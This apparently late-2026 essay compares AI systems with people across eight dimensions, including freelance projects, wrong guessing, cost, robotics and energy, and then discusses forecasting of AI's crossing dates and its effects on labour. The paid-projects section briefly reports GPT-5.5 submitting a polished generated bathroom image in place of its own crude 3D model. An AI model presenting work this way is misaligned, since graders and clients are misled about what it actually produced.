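The published profiles mostly leave out robots, prices and energy, and many of the AI systems they cover are more than a year old. A comparison for the end of 2026 is more useful if it takes the best current figure on each dimension, whichever system achieved it. No single system leads on every dimension, so these figures describe AI systems as a group.

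### The hardest problem solved

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. Mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis since it was proposed in 1859. It concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how regularly prime numbers occur.

The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers confirmed within a day that the code compiled and proved the right statement, and that several independent checking programs accepted it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check of nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems, which found no errors. He also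 confirmed a 76,000-line version that appeared five days after the first.

This was a victory for a person working with an AI over people working without one. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge guided Claude for months. Claude had failed when Anthropic earlier asked it to prove the hypothesis, though it found a new result about the zeta function. AI systems need less help with easier problems. According to the same Quanta report, most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October 2026 came from a single prompt each.

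Mathematicians also want to understand a proof, and neither people nor AI is clearly better on that dimension yet. Alpöge said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's guide to the argument, which he wrote with three AI systems, is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen statements it does not prove.

### Paid projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 240 projects that professionals had already completed, including architectural plans, animated videos and data analysis. Most came from freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours through the hiring site Upwork. An AI system receives the client's instructions and files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

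In October 2025 the best system succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 17.9 percent for the previous version, Fable 5.1, and 20.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Better test conditions explain part of the rise since 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, later systems had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticized each draft. Under these conditions, Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent. The jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is harder to explain this way, because only a few months separated them.

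The human figure is 100 percent by definition, because the professional's work is the standard. A second freelancer given the same instructions would sometimes do worse than the first, so a typical professional would probably score below 100 percent, though nobody has measured how far below.

The graders' reliability is also less certain than their agreement rate suggests. In 2025 they agreed with one another 94.4 percent of the time, but nearly all the AI work was bad. Two graders who each accepted 3 percent of projects at random would have agreed about 94 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI work improved.

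Automated graders are worse than people at grading. The Center for AI Safety tested one that accepted 17.9 percent of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while people accepted 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a view of its own crude 3D model. A grader had to open the model to notice the substitution.

Experienced freelancers therefore remain ahead, at least on the kinds of work in the index, which excludes physical work, teamwork and projects that require talking to the client.

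### Knowing when one does not know

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, gives them factual questions in fields such as law, health and software, and allows them to decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate of wrong guessing as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions declined).

In the autumn of 2026 the rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for its Gemini 4 Carbon. It was 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

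A model can answer more questions correctly than another and still be worse at declining the ones it would get wrong. The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and its 11 percent rate of wrong guessing imply that it got about 59 percent of the questions right and 5 percent wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68 percent right, but its net score was only 46, so it got about 22 percent wrong. That makes its rate of wrong guessing about 69 percent, even higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's. Carbon is the better choice for someone who can't check the answers, though someone who can might prefer Fable 5.1.

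The firm gives no human figure, and a fair one would be hard to produce. A student in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers should guess every time, so the student's rate would be close to 100 percent. If each wrong answer lost a point, the student might decline many questions. Researchers would have to set the penalty and decide whether a lawyer should answer the medical questions.

### Speed

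The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project in the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety says that current models finish some of this work in minutes, including digital art and coding that would take a person hours. The models still cannot do some work that professionals do quickly, such as transcribing music. They were no less likely to succeed on projects that took people longer, so METR's time horizon does not describe this kind of work.

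The most capable AI settings can be slow. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes per task on Artificial Analysis's main index and more than four minutes to begin its reply. A person who already knows the answer to a question would answer much sooner. Faster models and settings are available, but they usually give lower-quality answers.

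AI's speed on large projects comes partly from using many copies at once. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model took 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) reports that about 1,000 copies worked on it. That is up to 30,000 hours of work, or about 15 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. The project finished very quickly, but the amount each copy achieved per hour was much less impressive.

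### Cost per finished project

The average project in the Remote Labor Index cost $633, and the median cost $200. The Center for AI Safety limited Fable 5 to $150 a project. Buyers also have to pay for failed attempts, so suppose a buyer always tries AI first and hires a freelancer if it fails. The expected cost is

A + (1 − p) × H,

where A is the cost of one AI attempt, p is the AI's chance of success, and H is the freelancer's price. Trying AI first saves money when p is greater than A ÷ H.

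If a freelancer charges $633 for a project and an AI attempt costs $150, trying AI first and hiring the freelancer if it fails saves money only if AI succeeds more than 24 percent of the time. At Fable 5's success rate of 15.8 percent, the expected cost is $683, which is more than hiring the freelancer directly. At Fable 5.2's 41.3 percent, it falls to about $522. For a $200 project, AI would have to succeed more than 75 percent of the time, so hiring the freelancer directly is still cheaper.

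These rough estimates assume that every attempt uses the full $150, though most probably cost less. But they also assume that AI succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects. In 2025 the best system completed 2.5 percent of the projects, but these made up only 1.2 percent of the total value, so its successes were mostly on cheaper ones. The estimates also leave out the time the buyer spends checking the work. Graders took 11 minutes on average, and they had a professional's version to compare it against.

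AI has a much larger cost advantage in programming. In *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026), Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 attempts at website-programming tasks, at a total cost of $75, or $1.29 per success. The paper gives no human times, but a programmer earning $50 an hour would have to finish each task in about a minute and a half to match that price.

### Learning and remembering after training

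In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 0 out of 10 for storing long-term memories, on a scale where a well-educated adult would score 10. Newer systems partly work around this by saving notes and rereading them in later conversations. The notes preserve facts better than skills, because the model itself does not change as it works.

Developers use the same workaround when they give a model instructions at the start of a conversation. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links to a copy of one model's instructions, which is 950,000 characters long, or about two novels. The model can read that much in a few minutes, which no person could do. But a new employee who read the instructions once would remember some of them the next day, while the model has to receive them again for each new conversation.

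Researchers could compare people and AI directly by teaching both the same unfamiliar job and testing them a month later. Without such a test, the 2025 score is the best available figure, and people are probably still well ahead.

### Physical skill

Running is the easiest physical skill to compare, because people and robots can cover the same distance. In April 2026 a humanoid robot made by the Chinese phone company Honor ran a half marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, while the best human time is about 57 minutes. The achievement was running on two legs, since a car would have been faster. Only a few years earlier, humanoid robots ran badly.

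Grasping and moving objects is harder to score. Language models have recently become much better at controlling robots. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent, up from 27.6 percent for Fable 5.1. Anthropic, quoted by Mowshowitz, says Fable 5.2 outperformed most AI systems built specifically to control robots. The model also controlled physical robots that solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap.

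On AA-Robotics, a different test, GPT-6.2 Astra led with a score of 79. Artificial Analysis describes the tasks as basic and is adding harder ones. Neither test includes a human score, but most adults could presumably do nearly all the basic tasks. Household work combines many such actions with objects the robot has never seen. Unlike the half marathon, it has no standard test or human record, but people are still ahead, as Moravec's paradox would suggest.

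### Energy

In August 2025 Google reported that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity. A resting adult, who uses about 100 watts, uses that much energy in about nine seconds. A person who takes a minute to write a short answer therefore uses about seven times as much energy as Gemini.

AI may lose this advantage on long tasks. O'Shei gives an average cost of $26.54 for each of Fable 5.2's 45-minute tasks. If 2 percent of that paid for electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, each task used about 5 kilowatt-hours, as much as a resting adult uses in 53 hours. The 2 percent is only a guess, and the energy estimate changes in proportion to it.

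The comparison also depends on which energy uses are counted. Google's figure leaves out training the model, and the human figure leaves out growing food, heating an office and raising the person for 20 years.

### The eight results together

The table gives the reference human and the best AI figure for each dimension. Physical skill has two rows because the verdicts differ.

| Dimension and unit | Reference human | Human figure | Best AI figure | Ahead |
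|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest problem: proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Best mathematicians without AI | None in 167 years | Proved with expert guidance, November 2026 | AI with an expert |
| Paid projects: share acceptable | Experienced freelancer | 100%, by definition | 41.3%, November 2026 | People |
| Not knowing: rate of wrong guessing | None measured | None | 4%, autumn 2026 | No verdict |
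| Speed: time per project | Experienced freelancer | 11.5 hours (median) | Minutes on some projects, 2026 | AI, on work it can finish |
| Cost: dollars per finished project | Experienced freelancer | $633 (average) | About $522 if AI tries first, November 2026 (estimate) | AI on expensive projects, people on cheap ones |
| Memory: points for storing new memories | Well-educated adult | 10, by definition | 0, 2025 | People |
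| Physical skill: half-marathon time | Best runner | About 57 minutes | 50 minutes 26 seconds, April 2026 | Robots |
| Physical skill: score on basic robot tasks | None measured | None, presumably near 100 | 79, November 2026 | People, probably |
| Energy: watt-hours per short answer | Adult taking one minute | 1.7 | 0.24, August 2025 | AI |

The half marathon is the only row with measured results for both a person and a machine on the same task, though they ran in different races. Each of the other rows relies on a definition or an estimate, or lacks a human score.

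### Advantages with no human counterpart

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed advantages, some of them in hardware, that a digital mind would have over a biological one. A nerve cell can fire about 200 times a second, while a computer processor of the time ran at about 2 billion cycles a second. Signals travel much faster in electronics than along nerves, and engineers can add more processors and storage, while a brain has to fit inside a skull. Computers have had most of these advantages for decades.

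Bostrom's software advantages are more recent. One of them, copying, is now in everyday use. Vonk describes an operating system that Fable 5.2 wrote from scratch for an engineer, using over a thousand copies of itself for eight days. A company that finds an excellent engineer can't quickly hire a thousand more with the same skills. But someone still has to check what the copies produce, and copying helps less when each step depends on the one before.

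AI systems share memory only partly. Bostrom imagined that copies of an AI could regularly combine what they had learned, so that each would know everything the others did. Current systems can read one another's notes, but each has to process the text and can hold only a limited amount at once. One copy's practice at a task does not make the others more skilled unless the developer uses the results to train a new version.

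Bostrom also listed being able to edit a digital mind, add new abilities to it, and give many copies the same goals. Developers do all three to some extent. They retrain models and connect them to new tools, such as cameras and robot arms. But they still cannot reliably remove a specific thing a model has learned, and copies with the same goal can interpret it differently.

The table has no separate rows for these advantages because there is no human figure to compare them with. Their effects appear in the other rows, especially speed.

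### Changing the reference human

The next table repeats the comparison with two other reference humans. Many of these verdicts are judgments, because nobody has tested either group on most of the dimensions.

| Dimension | Against the average adult | Against the best expert |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest problem | AI | AI with an expert |
| Paid projects | AI, probably | People |
| Not knowing | No verdict | No verdict |
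| Speed | AI | AI, on work it can finish |
| Cost | AI, probably | Unclear |
| Memory | People | People |
| Running | Robots | Robots |
| Basic robot tasks | People, probably | People, probably |
| Energy, short answers | AI | AI, unless the expert answers within nine seconds |

Paid projects is the only row where the leader clearly depends on which reference human the AI is compared with, because the AI's result lies between the two. Most adults have never designed a ring in 3D or animated an advertisement, so a client would probably accept fewer than 41 percent of their attempts. The robot's half marathon beats both the average adult and the champion. On memory, almost any adult could beat GPT-5's score.

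It is unclear whether AI costs less than the best experts. They charge more than ordinary freelancers, which makes a $150 AI attempt look cheap, but their clients also expect better work, so the AI is less likely to succeed.

People who know an organization well are also harder to replace than a freelancer with written instructions. Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October scored 65 percent on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two rated highest on Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

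Verdicts can also change within a dimension, depending on which people the machine is compared with. The robot that solved a puzzle cube beat the many adults who can't solve one, but an expert can do it in a few seconds.

### The choice of dimensions

Choosing these eight dimensions is a judgment. Speed, cost and energy are all measures of efficiency, so a list that includes all three counts much the same advantage of AI three times. Adding scientific knowledge would give AI another win. On GPQA Diamond, the science test in the four-axis study, experts with doctorates scored 65 percent and skilled people from other fields with web access scored 34 percent, according to Artificial Analysis. Both scores are far below the best model's. Adding comforting a frightened child, repairing an old house and running a meeting would probably give people more wins.

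The number of rows each side wins therefore means little. But adding rows could not make either side dominant as long as freelancers do paid work better than AI and robots run half marathons faster than people.

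## Forecasting with many crossing dates, 1957 to 2026

Machines pass people at running and at freelance work in different years, so anyone forecasting when machines will "pass people" has to say which ability they mean, or how many abilities.

### The first crossing and the last

Suppose machines pass a stated reference human at ability 1 on date t₁, at ability 2 on date t₂, and so on up to ability n. The first crossing is the earliest of these dates, min(t₁, …, tₙ). Machines are at least level with the reference human at all n abilities by the latest date, max(t₁, …, tₙ).

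The table shows an imaginary machine with five abilities. The reference human scores 100 on each, and the machine gains two points a year on each.

| Ability | Crossing date | Score in 2005 | Score in 2023 | Score in 2045 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 2005 | 100 | 136 | 180 |
| B | 2015 | 80 | 116 | 160 |
| C | 2020 | 70 | 106 | 150 |
| D | 2030 | 50 | 86 | 130 |
| E | 2045 | 20 | 56 | 100 |
| Average | 2023 | 64 | 100 | 144 |

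The first crossing is in 2005 and the last is in 2045. The machine matches or exceeds people on most of the abilities from 2020, and its average reaches the human level in 2023. Two forecasters who agree about every ability could still name dates 40 years apart if one means the first crossing and the other means the last.

Uncertainty usually pushes the last crossing later still. If each of the five abilities has an even chance of a crossing by 2030, and the dates are independent, the chance that all five crossings have happened by then is (1/2)⁵, or about 3 percent. The chance of at least one is about 97 percent. For an even chance of all five, each would need a probability of about 87 percent. Real crossing dates are not independent, because a better chip or training method helps with many abilities at once. If the dates moved together perfectly, the chance of all five would be 50 percent.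 Whatever the correlation, the chance of all five can't be higher than the chance for the hardest ability.

Katja Grace's point about the first human-level AI follows from the same arithmetic. If T is the date of the last crossing and the machine gains rᵢ points a year on ability i, its lead on that ability at T is

rᵢ × (T − tᵢ).

The machine's lead over people is zero only on the ability where it reached human level last. In 2045 the imaginary machine is level with people on E and 80 points ahead on A. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) concludes that such a machine may seem less "human-level" than "very super-human".

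Chess shows roughly how large the lead could be. By 2020, 14 years after programs passed the highest human rating, the best program was rated 676 points above that rating. If a machine had matched people at everything else that year and played chess as well as that program, it would probably have scored about 98 points in 100 games against the highest-rated player in history.

The argument assumes that machines keep improving after they pass people and that the crossing dates are spread out. The first assumption fails where performance has an upper limit, such as perfect accuracy in addition. The second would fail if one advance let machines surpass people at all the remaining abilities within a year. Their leads on those abilities would then be small, but they would still have made decades of progress in arithmetic and chess.

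A stricter standard can make the last crossing later, but never earlier. AI Impacts distinguishes AI that can match a person at any price from AI that can do so while costing no more than the person, and the second cannot come before the first. Comparing AI with a more skilled person can also make the crossing later. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, Grace (2015) asked how long AI would take to get from an ordinary person's level to Einstein's. In chess, AI took about half a century to get from beginner to champion level.

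### Simon and other early forecasters

In a speech in November 1957, Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics valued. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do".

Simon's chess forecast covered only one ability, and it took four times as long as he predicted, until Deep Blue won its match in 1997. His 1965 forecast was for the last crossing, when machines could do all human work, and it was still unfulfilled 61 years later. He had allowed only ten more years for this than for chess.

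The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists similar forecasts by other pioneers. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Moravec, who later imagined machines reaching different human abilities decades apart, wrote in 1988 that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010. The site lists forecasts that failed or are still open, but none that came true, so it can't show how often such forecasts fail. These three forecasts share the fault of giving a single date for many abilities, which machines were surpassing at very different times.

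### What the expert surveys asked

Later forecasts came from surveys of hundreds of researchers rather than from single pioneers, but each survey still needed a definition of the event. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked in 2012 and 2013 about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports on 352 researchers who answered AI Impacts' first survey, which asked about machines that could do every task. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a 2019 survey, used a threshold of more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks. For the largest survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023.

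| Survey date | What machines must do | Even odds by | Even odds that all jobs are automatable |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 | Not asked |
| 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2019 | Over 90% of tasks, better than the median paid worker | 2060 | Not included |
| 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 | 2164 |
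| 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2019 definition leaves out the last tenth of tasks, which would have the latest crossing dates, yet its date is almost the same as the 2016 and 2022 dates, which cover all tasks. Respondents may not have paid much attention to the difference.

Forecasts also changed considerably over time. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that some people who answered in 2016 answered again in 2019, and their combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for machines being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier.

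The form of the question also affected the forecasts. In 2023, half the respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance, and their combined forecast was 17 years. The other half gave the probability for fixed years, such as 20 years ahead, and their answers implied a 50 percent chance in 34 years. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight.

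### Every task and every job

The last two columns of the table contradict each other. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job better and more cheaply, so the date for jobs should not be later than the date for tasks. In 2023 the forecast date for jobs was about 70 years later. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* points out that each respondent got only one of the two questions, so no individual had to notice the contradiction. The question about tasks got 1,714 answers, and the question about jobs got 774.

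Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations. Some respondents may have thought of jobs, but not tasks, as involving physical work. Others may have answered about when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, makes the same mistake when it describes the later date as requiring economic deployment. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, but this would explain the 70-year gap only if respondents thought a disaster was likely.

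The order of the questions may be the best explanation. Before giving a date for all jobs, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last, so they had just thought about a late crossing. People asked about "every task" without those earlier questions probably thought of typical tasks and underestimated the latest crossing date.

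Another answer from 2023 supports this. Respondents expected machines to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 2050. That is three years after the date they gave for machines being able to do every task, even though solving such a problem is one of those tasks.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), Tom Adamczewski combines the answers to both questions and gets a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. This 55-year span summarizes what the researchers believed better than either 2047 or 2116.

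### The newest survey and the surprises since

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with exceptional records at prediction. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers from April and May 2026. The panel's definition of AGI is a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much as the professional. This definition doesn't require robots or the hardest tenth of office work, so AGI could arrive long before the last crossing.

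The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Taken together, the experts' answers imply a 40 percent chance by 2050 (half of 80 percent) and even odds in the late 2050s. Headlines that give 2050 as the date of even odds omit the condition that agreement comes before 2100.

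These answers may already be out of date. The experts' median forecast was that the longest METR time horizon at 80 percent success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours.

Mathematics was a bigger surprise. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, according to *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or help solve such a problem by 2040. Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem, in November 2026.

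Todd found that forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue, but that most were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The abilities came sooner than they expected, so their employment forecasts might also have been wrong if jobs disappeared as soon as machines surpassed people at parts of the work.

Accuracy in short-term forecasts is little help in predicting the last crossing. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from 421 people, and those who expected human-level AI soon did about as well as those who expected it much later.

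### The weakest step

A job has its own crossing date. If it needs only abilities A and C from the first table, a machine can do all of it from 2020. If it also needs E, people have to do part of it until 2045.

That remaining part can set the output of the whole job. When different workers or machines do each step, output is

min(q₁, q₂, …, qₙ),

where q is the amount each step can handle in a day. If AI can research, write and illustrate 100 reports a day but a person can check only ten, the firm finishes ten. Doubling the speed of the AI changes nothing.

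When one person does every step of a job, their output is limited by the time they still spend on the steps AI doesn't do. If AI instantly does the work that took 30 hours of a 40-hour week, the worker can produce at most four times as much. If AI does 38 hours of the work, the limit is twenty times, and if it does all 40, the worker's time no longer limits output. Automating the last few hours raises the limit more than automating the first thirty, so the last abilities machines acquire could have the largest economic effects.

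One weak step can also undo good work in the others. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If five steps each succeed 99 percent of the time, the product is sound 95 percent of the time. If one of them instead succeeds only half the time, that falls to 48 percent.

Scientific research may already work this way. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analyzed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists also followed up after about a third of their requests, for example to have the answer checked or revised. Faster reading and writing will not speed up a project that is waiting for an experiment. The study did not measure how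 much more the scientists discovered by using ChatGPT.

The case against the weakest-step argument is that firms can change the steps. Shoe factories did this when they stopped carving a last for each customer and used standard ones. AI Impacts imagines AI replacing all hairdressers by offering slightly worse but very cheap haircuts. Machines would then take over the whole job without becoming better at it than people.

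AI may also have large effects before it matches people at every ability. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Economic growth reaches 15 percent a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, although people still do more than half of the work. This is a scenario, not a forecast. In the paper's modest scenario, unemployment rises by a tenth of a percentage point.

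The weakest step is therefore most likely to hold back automation where nobody is free to remove that step. Shoe buyers could accept a looser fit, but a hospital can't drop the step in which someone takes responsibility for a diagnosis.

### Radiology since 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. He drew a conclusion about a whole job from a forecast about one ability, reading images.

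AI can now do part of a radiologist's work. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes systems that detect abnormalities, measure tumors and pick out urgent scans, and some that draft an interpretation. Nearly all radiologists now use AI every day, according to *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists* (Dans, 2026).

The conclusion about the job was wrong. Demand for radiologists rose 26 percent over the ten years, according to Dans. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that their average salary was $571,000 in 2025. A count of working radiologists would be a more direct test, but hospitals probably wouldn't pay so much for people they no longer needed.

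*Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technicians. This popular figure is weaker evidence because technicians operate the scanners, while radiologists interpret the results. The shortage suggests that hospitals want more scans but doesn't show who reads them.

Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, Bolt (2026) presents this admission as a sign that AI raises productivity without eliminating jobs. One occupation is too little evidence for that conclusion, especially one that became famous because the forecast failed. Human computing was also a skilled occupation, and machines eliminated it within about two decades.

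Human computers had little left to do once machines could calculate, but radiologists also advise other doctors, perform procedures such as biopsies, and answer for the diagnosis. Wu adds that nobody can safely hand over a task without understanding it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. Cheaper or faster reading may also lead doctors to order more scans, much as demand for cheaper cloth once kept factory weavers in work. Radiologists would lose this protection if AI could do the rest of their job, or if hospitals and regulators stopped requiring a person to check its work.

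### Whether the earlier eras are a guide

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They treat inventing a method, building useful products with it and adopting those products as separate stages. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but hospitals, courts and factories have to change their rules, training and layout before they benefit. Electric motors did little for factory productivity until owners redesigned their buildings around them, about forty years after the first power stations. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many people to move into supervising AI.

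Evidence from the past two years is mixed. The absence of large effects on GDP and employment fits their view. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025, a small share but more than the 4 percent most forecasters had expected. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. Superforecasters had expected $90 billion five months later.

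Many people outside AI companies also seem to expect jobs to change more slowly than AI's abilities. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39 percent of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5 percent of US workers expect it to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then. Among staff at Anthropic, which published the study, 91 percent expect AI to be capable of such a discovery and over half expect it to be able to do that much of their work. The staff know the technology better, but they also have a stake in it, and their work is unusually easy to do by computer.

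The opposing argument is that people kept working through the earlier eras because each machine did only a few things, so a displaced weaver or clerk could move to work that no machine could do. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines full AGI as a system that does essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as top experts and can also acquire new skills. It could do any job that people do mainly by computer or telephone, probably faster and more cheaply. If it could also learn new jobs as soon as they appeared, displaced workers would have no cognitive work to move to, much as horses were left without work once trucks and tractors could do their jobs.

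Economists usually reply that people could still find work even if AI were better at everything. If the supply of AI is limited, it is most profitable to use it where its lead is largest and leave the rest to people. But that work might not pay enough to live on, as in Wiener's example of the laborer with a shovel, and the supply of AI grows with each new data center. Physical work and jobs in which customers want a person are safer, at least until robots improve.

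AI might also bring the remaining crossings sooner by helping to build its successors, which a spinning mule could not do. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They mean a system that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers. They moved their forecast earlier after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. The weakest-step argument applies to AI research too, since faster thinking doesn't by itself supply more chips or finish experiments sooner.

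Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the next twenty years, and the no-refuge argument could be right about what follows. Their view concerns the speed of adoption, while the no-refuge argument concerns what happens once machines can learn anything people can. The main disagreement is over who will do the new tasks. People did many of the new operations that factories created because no machine could learn one by practice. People have the same advantage today, since current AI stores little of what it learns on the job. If AI systems learn to do new work from a few weeks' experience, as a new employee does, the earlier eras will be a much poorer guide to who does the new tasks.
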